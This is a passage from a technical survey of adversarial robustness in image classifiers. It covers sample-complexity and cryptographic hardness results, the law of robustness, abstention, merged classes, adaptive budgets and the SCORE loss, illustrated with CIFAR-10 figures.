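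With the chosen radii, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. Raising the dimension therefore causes the distance to fall in the simplified case, but high dimension alone does not make the distance small. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 would have a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 means an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10. The simplified case thus gives the direction of the trend but does not explain why ordinary networks fail at such small budgets.

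The evidence from real networks is correlational. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and method, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The correlation is also imperfect. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy has participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, so it gained much of its robustness while its sets kept a very high dimension.

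The sampling method may produce part of the correlation. A million pictures of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the full 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's samples have almost the same ratio, and they needed only a slight change before the network became confident. A robust network requires larger changes, which remove more of the original noise and lower the ratio, so the method itself partly links dimension to distance from noise.

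The 0.9 threshold also selects different kinds of input for different networks. Ordinary networks often give more than 95% probability to their answers on test photographs, but robust networks give only 60% to 70% when they are right. Most photographs that a robust network classifies correctly therefore fall outside its perceptual manifold. Lowering the threshold for robust networks would show how much of the drop in dimension comes from their lower confidence.

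Better evidence would come from training networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing them any attacked pictures, and then measuring their robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training could reduce the dimension, but they have not run this experiment. Their stronger claim, that robustness is impossible until the dimensions match those of human concepts, conflicts with the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues. That rule divides the whole cube, including all the noise, among the classes and is still robust wherever the classes are well separated.

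### Photographs as a stand-in for human perception

The estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions for human concepts comes from photographs in datasets, without any tests on people. People would also recognise a cat in a line drawing, in a photographic negative or behind a layer of speckle, and CIFAR-10 contains none of these. If we add random noise of up to 8 levels to every cat photograph, people still see cats, but the set then extends in all 3,072 directions. Its participation ratio stays at about 10, because the noise adds only about 1 to a total variance of roughly 190. The ratio therefore measures where most of the variation lies and can miss most of the directions in which people tolerate change.

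The comparison also uses photographs to sample the perceptual manifold for people, but altered noise for networks. An ordinary network confidently classifies most photographs too, so sampling its manifold from photographs would give a participation ratio close to 10. The difference of 3,050 dimensions therefore depends on starting the network's samples from noise.

It still reflects a real mismatch. No one would call the noise pictures cats, and Feather and colleagues confirmed in controlled experiments that people cannot recognise similar pictures. But the size of the human set is unknown. Measuring it the same way would mean starting from noise and using a person's responses to adjust the picture until that person confidently saw a cat. Feather and colleagues point out that nobody has the access to the brain that this requires. *MAME*, a method from 2026, instead uses people's judgements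 to guide a search for metamers. A similar search applied to whole categories could begin to show how many unfamiliar pictures people accept as cats.

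## Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

Human vision may be evidence that a robust classifier exists, but a training algorithm must still find one from limited data, in a feasible amount of time, and store it in a network of limited size. The algorithm also requires a specification of which alterations the attacker may use. Theorists have constructed problems in which a robust classifier exists but one of these requirements prevents training from producing it.

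### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues study two classes that form overlapping clouds of points. An input with label *y* (+1 or −1) is *y*θ plus normally distributed noise, where θ is a list of *d* numbers unknown to the learner. They assume that θ has an ℓ2 norm of √*d*, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and that the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of at most a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>.

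Suppose *d* is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single labelled example gives a poor estimate of each entry of θ, because the noise is five times the size of the entry. But a classifier can still use these estimates by multiplying each entry of a new input by the matching estimate and adding up the results. It is wrong on only about one input in 20,000, because most of the noise cancels in the sum.

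An attacker who can change each entry of the input by 0.25 can choose every change to count against the correct label. The estimates of θ's entries average about 4 in absolute value, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,000. That is as large as the average score, so the classifier is wrong on about half of all attacked inputs. If the learner averages ten examples to estimate θ, the same attack almost never succeeds.

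For perturbation budgets up to ¼ (and not extremely small), the number of examples *n* needed for a robust error of 1% satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where *c* and *C* are constants. The lower bound assumes that θ is itself random and that the noise is as large as the model allows. It holds for every learning algorithm. After a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list *z* of small numbers. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from the two classes are centred on *z* and −*z*. The attacker shifts both centres to zero, and the learner can no longer tell the classes apart.

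For CIFAR-10 images, √*d* is only about 55. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, by Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn, argues that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle in general. If one of *N* candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing time can test them all under attack on the training set and keep the best. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

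The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of noise. If every entry of an input is 1 or −1, a learner can round away any change smaller than 1, as in Nakkiran's example, and a single training example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea by adding a fixed layer that pushes pixel values towards black or white. The layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where the pictures are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. The later gains from synthetic pictures also suggest that a shortage of data had limited robust accuracy.

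### Altered inputs that the data say nothing about

Gourdeau and colleagues require the classifier to give every altered input the label that is correct for that altered input, and they make no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. Their example with two bits that always agree is typical. Even if the attacker can flip only one bit, no learner can guarantee robustness from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the length of the string. The only exceptions are trivial problems with at most two possible rules, which disagree on every input.

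Random data can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the inputs are random bit strings, and the true rule returns "yes" only if 40 particular bits are all 1. Two candidate rules use different sets of 40 bits. Only about one random string in a trillion satisfies a given rule, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no" and fit both rules. But an attacker who flips up to 20 bits can make more than half of all strings satisfy one rule and not the other, so any learner is wrong on at least a quarter of attacked inputs, averaged over the two rules.

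Rules of this kind become learnable if the attacker can flip only about log *n* bits in a string of length *n*. The learner can find short rules from the data, and the attacker cannot flip enough bits to satisfy long ones. A learner can also find the rule if it can request labels for inputs it chooses. It starts with a string of ones and changes one bit at a time to see which bits turn the answer to "no". For photographs, this would mean asking people to label altered pictures during training.

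### Classes that need a classifier from outside the class

The corrupted-instance definition avoids the problem of unknown labels, because an altered input keeps the label of the original. But *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) identifies another obstacle. The paper measures the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, the learner can choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on its examples, and it needs only a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. For robust learning, the paper gives a class with a VC dimension of 1 from which no learner can reliably choose a robust classifier, however many examples it sees.

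A finite version shows why. It has 3,000 widely separated inputs, all correctly labeled +1. Each classifier in the class returns +1 except at 1,000 isolated flaws, each near a different input, where it returns −1. No two classifiers have a flaw in the same place. The data come from 2,000 of the inputs, and one classifier has no flaws near any of them.

A learner with 1,000 examples can choose a classifier with no flaws near the inputs it has seen, but that classifier will have 1,000 flaws elsewhere. On average, at least 500 of them are near unseen inputs that can occur, so an attacker succeeds on at least a quarter of the data. More examples would solve this version of the problem, but Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many versions of increasing size into one class for which no number of examples is enough.

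The solution is to let the learner return a classifier from outside the class, which is called improper learning. A majority vote of any three of these classifiers has no flaws, because no two of them share a flaw. Montasser and colleagues prove that improper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension, although their method may need a number of examples exponential in that dimension.

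Two papers from 2026 avoid the need for exponentially many examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains classifiers on many random resamples of the data, choosing each to make the fewest errors under attack, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, instead form each training set by keeping each example with probability one half. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, each trained classifier makes no errors under attack on its own training examples, so only classifiers trained without a given example can misclassify a permitted alteration of it. Up to a constant factor, both methods need no more examples than ordinary learning does in the worst case.

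This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. The worst-case guarantee for linear classifiers requires about *d* examples with or without an attacker. The two clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, which needs only one example there, while robust learning needs up to about √*d*.

The new methods can still take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that the number of classifiers in the vote must sometimes be exponential in the VC dimension, however much data is available. For example, the number can be 2,047 for a VC dimension of 10, though it is much smaller for many natural classes.

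The guarantees are also of little use for current image networks. These networks can fit randomly labelled training images, which suggests that their VC dimension is too large for the bounds to be informative. Adversarial training only approximates the step of finding the classifier with the fewest errors under attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce overfitting.

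### A label bit beside a coded copy

Finding a robust classifier can also take too much computation. The clearest construction comes from *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The construction is based on a function *F* that uses a secret key to turn a string of bits *x* into a single bit. Without the key, no fast algorithm can predict *F(x)* for a new *x* better than guessing, even after seeing many pairs of *x* and *F(x)*.

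Each input starts with a bit that gives its class. After it comes a coded copy of *x* followed by one more bit, which is *F(x)* for class 0 and the opposite of *F(x)* for class 1. A simple code repeats every bit three times. If *x* is 10 and *F(x)* is 1, the two possible inputs are:

| Class | Label bit | Coded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 111 000 111 |
| 1 | 1 | 111 000 000 |

An ordinary learner soon learns that the first bit is always correct. An attacker who can change one bit can make the first bit useless by setting it to 0 in every input. A classifier with the key ignores the first bit and takes a majority vote within each group of three, which undoes any single change. It then computes *F(x)* and checks whether the last group matches. This classifier is fast and perfectly robust, but a learner without the key can only guess *F(x)*. With a better error-correcting code, the classifier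 with the key can tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits.

The construction requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Gourdeau and colleagues give a version that requires only a rule that is hard to learn from examples. Their input contains repeated copies of every bit of *x* and a single bit for the label. Nakkiran's second example replaces *F* with a function that no fast algorithm can compute, even with a key. A robust classifier still exists in that case, but it takes too long to run.

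Earlier constructions also pair an easily read label with a hard problem. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed two classes whose robust difference lies in only a few directions of high-dimensional data. They proved that a learner limited to querying averages over the data, as most standard training methods effectively are, needs exponentially many queries to find this difference. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces this restriction with a cryptographic assumption. In its problem, each class 0 example is a 0 followed by a string from a generator whose output looks random, and each class 1 example is a 1 followed by a truly random string.

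A classifier can tell the two kinds of string apart using a secret piece of information called a trapdoor. But Degwekar and colleagues point out that the trapdoor works only on unaltered strings, so the classifier has to try every possible set of changed bits. For a 1,000-bit string, there are about 167 million possible sets if the attacker changes up to three bits, and more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the attacker changes up to ten.

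Learning to generate realistic examples does not necessarily help either. In another problem from Degwekar and colleagues, class 0 consists of strings that satisfy a fixed set of linear equations, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can easily produce new members of both classes by combining examples it has seen. Once an attacker flips some bits at random, telling the classes apart becomes a standard hard problem in cryptography.

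### How much photographs resemble a cipher

The predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs resemble the label bit. A photograph's visible content corresponds to the coded copy, but it is not encrypted, so people can read it and adversarially trained networks learn to read much of it. In the cryptographic problems, an attack reduces every efficient learner to guessing. The best CIFAR-10 network labels about 75% of attacked pictures correctly, while guessing would give 10%.

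Degwekar and colleagues also prove, in the opposite direction, that any problem with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, can be turned into a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary picture classification produced new cryptography, so they suggest that researchers may not have found the right algorithm for natural problems yet. But their definition of "hard" requires one efficient attack that reduces every efficient learner to guessing, so the theorem leaves open whether raising robust accuracy from 75% to 95% is computationally hard.

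*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) shows that robust learning is not always harder than ordinary learning. The paper assumes that inputs follow a standard normal distribution. It compares the learner with the most accurate classifier that has at most a share *Kr* of inputs within distance *r* of its boundary, for every *r*. Flat boundaries meet this condition with *K* = 1. Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of that classifier, but their boundaries could pass close to a large share of the inputs.

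The new algorithm fits a polynomial with one extra variable that stands for distance. A constraint on the polynomial's slope turns this variable into upper and lower bounds on how far an attacker can move the score. Training keeps these bounds close together. The resulting classifier has nearly the best possible accuracy, and only a share proportional to *Kr* of the inputs lies within *r* of its boundary. If *Kr* is no larger than about the permitted loss of accuracy δ, the running time is roughly

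$$d^{\,K^2/\delta^2}$$

which is close to the best known time for ordinary learning of the same kind. For normally distributed inputs, robustness therefore adds little to the computation. The method is not practical for pictures, however. With *d* = 3,072, *K* = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10<sup>349</sup> steps, even without the logarithmic factors it omits. Lange and colleagues say that robustness for large modern systems is still far from reach.

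### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

A robust classifier may also need a much larger network than an accurate one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider models with *p* adjustable parameters that fit *n* examples with *d* numbers each. They prove that the Lipschitz constant *L*, which is lower for smoother models, satisfies

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

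up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit. About *n* parameters can be enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit, with *L* close to 1, needs about *nd*. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is 154 million instead of 50,000. At 50,000 parameters, *L* would be at least about 55, and a given margin would certify a radius only a fifty-fifth as large.

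The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. In a space with concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that it matches both positive and negative labels on *n* inputs is at most about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> meaningfully different functions, so for at least one of them to fit, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*².

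The theorem assumes that the inputs show concentration of measure, or are a mixture of groups that do. The labels must be partly random, and the model must fit them more closely than this randomness would allow on new data. The model's output must also vary smoothly with its parameters, which cannot be extremely large. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes a similar argument for classifiers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) considers a case where the parameters have no size limit.

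Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate "highly speculative". They assume an "effective" dimension much lower than the number of pixel values, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary pictures. Networks trained robustly on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

A large network does not guarantee robustness. One smooth fit with about *nd* parameters stores every training picture and places a bump around it, which doesn't help with new pictures. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling-law study had up to 316 million weights, more than 154 million, but their robust accuracy stayed below 75%. The theorem also allows a smaller network to be smooth if training stops before the network fits the random part of the labels.

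### When the attacker's metric is unknown

In the constructions so far, the learner knows in advance how the size of an alteration will be measured. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, describe a problem where a small robust classifier can exist only if the learner knows this.

In a simplified version, each input contains three copies of its label, each encrypted with a different secret key. The attacker may replace only one copy, and the metric determines which. The keys are so long that a small model has room for only one. For simplicity, the learner receives all three keys and has to choose what to store.

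If the learner knows that the attacker can change only the third copy, it stores the first key and always gets the right answer. But someone who chooses the metric after training can choose one that lets the attacker change the copy the model reads. The attacker then replaces that copy with an encryption of the opposite label, and the model is always wrong. A model with room for all three keys is robust under any of these metrics because it can take a majority vote.

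The full construction uses thousands of encrypted copies. For one choice of sizes, Döttling and colleagues calculate that a model robust under an unknown metric must be at least 250 times as large as one robust under a known metric. The limit on size is essential, because a model that stored all the training data could run the training after receiving the metric.

Designers of image classifiers face a similar uncertainty, because no known metric captures every change that people overlook. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that training against a learned perceptual distance can also help protect against other kinds of changes to a photograph. In the encrypted problem, the key to one copy doesn't help decrypt the others. Covering many metrics may therefore take much less additional capacity for photographs than for the encrypted problem.

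## Graded labels, abstention and merged classes

When a chain of inputs, each indistinguishable from the next, connects two classes, any classifier that tells the classes apart must label some pair of neighbours differently, regardless of its data or training. The remaining options are to change the answers a classifier may give or to change what counts as robust.

### Probabilities in place of labels

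The lights have intensities from 1 to 10, and people notice only differences of at least 10%. A classifier could output a probability of "bright" equal to the base-10 logarithm of the intensity, instead of calling each light dim or bright. The probability would be 0 at intensity 1 and 1 at intensity 10, and it would differ by less than 0.042 between any two lights that look the same.

The output still has to change along the chain. If it rises from 0 to 1 over *n* steps, at least one step must raise it by 1/*n* or more. That minimum is 0.04 for the 25-step chain of lights and about 0.03 for the 32-step chain between any two pictures, with changes of up to 8 levels per step. With hard labels, a single step has to change the answer completely, but the chain argument places little constraint on a classifier that only has to output probabilities.

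The problem returns when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. If a camera fires its flash whenever the probability of "bright" is below 0.5, it treats lights of 3.1 and 3.2 differently, although their outputs are 0.49 and 0.51. Izza and Marques-Silva raise this objection to definitions of robustness that allow the output to change slightly, since a slight change can still alter the predicted class. A lamp that adjusts its brightness in proportion to the output avoids the problem because it needs no threshold.

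Kim and Kwon give an example in which graded answers are optimal under attack. Three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can change a point's two coordinates by at most 1 in total, so all three classes can reach (0, 0). One optimal classifier gives each class a probability of one third there. It gives one half to each class at points that only two classes can reach, and 1 to the class at points that only one can reach. If it chooses a label at random with these probabilities, it is right a third of the time under attack. A classifier that always chose the first class at (0, 0) could do equally well, so the graded answer does not improve accuracy here. But the user can see from it that the input could have come from any of the three classes.

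The best answer can also change abruptly with the budget. If the third class moves even slightly to the left, it can no longer reach a point that the others can reach, and the lowest possible error drops from two thirds to one third. Kim and Kwon avoid such jumps by replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on the distance the attacker moves a point, such as (distance/ε)². The penalty for moving half of ε is 0.25, and the penalty for moving farther than ε is more than the attacker can gain from an error. With penalties of this kind, their proofs can use optimal probabilities that change at a limited rate.

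### Training on the spread of human labels

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected graded labels for photographs by asking 2,571 people to sort CIFAR-10 test pictures into the ten classes. They received 511,400 answers, about 51 for each picture. If 36 of 51 people call a picture a cat and 15 call it a dog, its label in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, is 0.71 "cat" and 0.29 "dog".

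They trained eight network architectures on these labels and tested them on the 50,000 pictures of the ordinary training set. Average accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels. On less similar pictures, such as zebras for the class "horse", average accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 49.4%. The networks trained on the new labels were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

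Graded labels worked better when they were set for each picture than for each class. Peterson and colleagues measured how badly a network's probabilities fitted human labels for pictures it had not trained on. For one architecture, this loss was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, 0.42 with graded labels set for each class, and 0.34 with graded labels set for each picture.

They also report that networks trained on human labels were significantly more resistant to adversarial attacks. The experiment predates AutoAttack, so stronger attacks might remove much of the gain. People labeled only unaltered pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how they would label the pictures along a chain from a dog to a cat.

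Most of the human labels are close to the ordinary ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored the uncertainty of each picture's label in CIFAR-10H, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. The paper found the scores useful for estimating how robust a classifier could be. Graded labels are less useful as a remedy for attacks, because most pictures that defeat robust networks still show a clear class. A network would also need human labels for altered pictures to learn how its answers should change under attack.

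### An "unsure" label

Letting a classifier answer "unsure" adds a label and therefore a boundary. Suppose the correct boundary between dim and bright lights is at 3, and the classifier answers "unsure" for lights between 2.73 and 3.3, which an unnoticeable change could move across that boundary. If intensities are spread evenly, these are 6.4% of all lights.

The classifier does worse by Kamberov's criterion when it can refuse. Each end of the "unsure" range is now a boundary, so 12.8% of lights look the same as some light with a different label, twice as many as before. But an attack that uses only unnoticeable changes can't make the classifier call a dim light "bright" or a bright one "dim", and at worst causes a refusal.

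With the "unsure" label, an attacker can force a refusal on 12.8% of lights instead of a wrong answer on 6.4%. Under constant attack, the label is therefore an improvement if a refusal does less than half as much harm as a mistake. When nobody is attacking, the classifier still refuses 6.4% of lights, for no benefit.

If we read "unsure" as "dim or bright", any two lights that look the same get compatible answers. "Dim or bright" is compatible with both "dim" and "bright", although "dim" and "bright" exclude each other. Compatibility, like looking the same, is not transitive, so the answers can change from "dim" to "bright" along a chain of lights without any two neighbouring answers contradicting each other.

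Kamberov warns against a common use of an extra label, marking unfamiliar inputs as "NA". Suppose the training data contain only some of the pictures in a group linked by chains. At least one training picture then has a Doppelgänger outside the training set. If the classifier labels everything outside that set "NA", it gives these two indistinguishable pictures different labels. A practical system would accept a wider range of inputs as familiar, but the same problem can arise at the edge of that range. Even so, an unnecessary "NA" for a clear photograph of a dog may do less harm than the label "cat".

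A system can use robustness certificates to decide when to abstain. Izza and Marques-Silva describe classifiers that flag any input whose label they cannot guarantee. Suppose a system answers only if it can certify that the network gives the same label to every picture within the attack budget of the one it received. The original picture is within that budget of any attacked version, so an attack can make the system abstain but cannot make it return a label different from the one the network gives the original.

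Current certificates would make such a system refuse very often. With the CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues, it would label only 35.84% of unaltered pictures correctly at a budget of 8/255, and refuse or mislabel the rest. Under attack it could answer even less often, because an altered picture may lack a certificate even when the original has one. An answer is guaranteed only if the original's label is stable out to twice the budget. A system could refuse less often by answering whenever the network is confident, but an attacker may be able to raise the network's confidence in a wrong label.

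Suppose a classifier labels every unaltered input correctly and, under attacks of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. Florian Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never refuses and is robust to attacks of size up to ε/2. The new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of its input for one that the original classifier labels, and returns that label. The search always finds a label because the unaltered input is among those points, and the label is correct because every point searched is within ε of the unaltered input. The search might take far too long, but the classifier exists. So if a problem has no classifier that is robust to attacks of size up to ε/2, refusal can prevent all errors under attacks of size up to ε only by also rejecting some unaltered inputs, as in the example of the lights.

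### Merging classes that people confuse

Another option is to merge labels. Kamberov's theorem allows at most as many labels as there are groups of inputs linked by chains, so merging can make a problem well defined.

Suppose the inputs are well-lit photographs of Labradors, Weimaraners, two breeds of cat, and crosses within each species. Within each species, photographs of the crosses could form a chain from one breed to the other. No animal is partway between a dog and a cat. If these chains are the only links, the photographs form two groups, so a regular classifier can separate dogs from cats, but none can use all four breed labels.

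Kamberov's pictures include a Labrador that MobileNetV2 labels "Weimaraner" after a single-step attack. If both breeds had shared the label "dog", the attack would not have changed the picture's label.

The merged classes have to match the groups. If the inputs include nearly black photographs, which link dogs to cats, merging breeds is not enough, and the only regular labeling gives every input the same label. Zhang and Sun note that a classifier that always predicts one class is completely consistent, but its accuracy on the original task can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. If the task itself has only one label, accuracy is perfect but the output carries no information.

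For any fixed network, merging labels cannot lower robust accuracy. If no permitted attack can move a picture out of "Labrador", none can move it out of "dog". Any gain depends on how many successful attacks stay within the merged class.

Networks trained on datasets with more classes lose a larger share of their correct answers under attack. The figures below are for ResNet-18 networks that Wang and colleagues trained with the method in *Robust Alignment*. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

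| Dataset | Number of classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 83.69% | 47.94% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 58.53% | 25.65% | 44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 46.77% | 17.88% | 38% |

This is weak evidence for merging, because the datasets contain different pictures and CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10. A better test would use CIFAR-100's 20 broader categories, such as "fish", which includes sharks, trout and three other classes. Researchers could add up a robust network's probabilities within each category and attack the network again, counting only changes of category as successes. Rescoring the old attacked pictures would overstate the gain, because the original attacks were designed to cause any wrong label, including "trout" for a shark, rather than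 a wrong category. Training a second network on the 20 categories would show whether giving up the fine distinctions also helps the network learn.

### Budgets that depend on the distance to the boundary

The usual definition of robustness applies the same budget to every input. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the budget should depend on how close the input is to another class. They prove that if a fixed budget is even slightly too large, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can disagree on half of all inputs.

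A fixed budget can also be too small. In their example, two points on the left are at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two on the right are at heights 0.9 and 2. The lower point on each side belongs to one class and the upper point to the other. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust to changes smaller than 0.1, which is the most the left pair allows. But on the right, this boundary is needlessly close to the lower point, since a boundary halfway between the two points would leave 0.55 on each side.

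Their definition compares a classifier with the Bayes classifier. Around each input, they draw the largest ball in which the Bayes classifier's label stays the same. A classifier succeeds on the input if it gives the correct label there and keeps that label throughout the ball. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has a similar aim. It looks for the most robust classifier that is still as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

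Under this definition, the Bayes classifier is robust without losing any accuracy, because every ball stops at the classifier's boundary. The chain argument still applies, but the resulting change of label no longer counts as a failure. If the correct boundary between dim and bright lights is at 3, the ball around a light of 2.99 has a radius of only 0.01, so an unnoticeable change to 3.01 still changes the label without violating the definition. Chowdhury and Urner thus give up the requirement that indistinguishable inputs get the same label. They also give up a fixed level of protection, which matters because an attacker has no reason to make smaller changes near the boundary.

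Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so they use the training data instead, setting each input's budget to a fraction of its distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, no point falls within the budgets of two inputs with different labels. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on inputs altered within these budgets still approaches perfect accuracy as data accumulate, if the labels are never random. Their experiments with neural networks used artificial data.

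For photographs, this substitute could set the budgets too high. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training pictures, and half of that distance is 27 levels out of 255. This is more than three times the usual budget of 8 levels, at which people already find some attacked pictures unrecognisable. For handwritten digits, half the smallest distance is 0.37, close to the budget of 0.4 at which Tramèr and colleagues could turn digits into other digits by hand.

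Other researchers vary the budget only during training and still test every picture at the full budget. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training had 56.56% clean accuracy and 25.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. MMA and HAT, two earlier methods that reduce the pressure on pictures near the boundary, raised clean accuracy to 60.60% and 59.19% but lowered robust accuracy to 18.40% and 23.75%. Wang and colleagues' method improved on standard training in both measures, with 58.53% clean and 25.65% robust accuracy. It also adds a loss term that makes the network's output change smoothly between altered versions of a picture, so the smaller training budgets may account for only part of the gain.

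### Comparing an altered picture with its own label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, keep the fixed budget but change the target. Let *p(y|x)* be the true probabilities of the labels for an input and *p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x)* the network's. The two definitions average these losses over the inputs *x*:

$$\text{usual:}\ \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big) \qquad \text{new:}\ \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

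KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and *x′* ranges over every input within the budget. Suppose the true probability of "bright" is 50% for one light and 54% for the next. The usual loss penalises a network for outputting 54% at the second light, because it compares every output within the budget with the first light's 50%. A network that reproduces all the true probabilities is therefore not optimal under the usual loss. Its loss is zero under the new one, which Pang and colleagues call the self-consistent robust error (SCORE).

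SCORE requires the true probabilities for altered inputs, which researchers do not have for photographs. If the losses use an ordinary distance instead of KL, however, the usual loss *R* limits the new one:

$$|R - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R + C$$

Here *C* is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over inputs. At first, lowering *R* also forces SCORE down. Once *R* falls below *C*, the lower limit on SCORE starts to rise, because the network's probabilities now change too little. In an artificial problem where *C* was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose while *R* kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adversarially trained networks overfit.

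In practice, they replaced KL divergence with squared error and kept the usual adversarial training. The table compares TRADES networks trained with each loss. The WideResNet-70-16 networks also used one million synthetic images.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, KL | Clean accuracy, squared error | AutoAttack, KL | AutoAttack, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.47% | 83.75% | 49.14% | 49.57% |
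| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% | 88.57% | 63.58% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46% | 63.99% | 33.49% | 33.65% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.5 points with almost no change in robust accuracy. The new loss may not be the only cause of this gain. The ResNet-18 run also capped the loss on each training step, and the larger networks trained for half as many epochs as the KL versions they are compared with. On a smaller WideResNet, changing only the weight of the TRADES consistency term raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.89%.

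For testing, Pang and colleagues keep the standard measure of robust accuracy, on the assumption that the most probable label never changes within the budget, although its probability may. If this assumption held for every input along a chain from dim to bright, the lights at both ends would have the same correct label. The assumption can hold for natural inputs only if the classes are far enough apart, and then a robust classifier already exists under the usual definition.

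Without the assumption, the yes-or-no version of SCORE is the error-region definition. Under that definition, the true labelling is robust even on a chain, although the labelling may give indistinguishable inputs different labels. Pang and colleagues also accept that, whatever the definition, a trade-off can remain when training data are limited.
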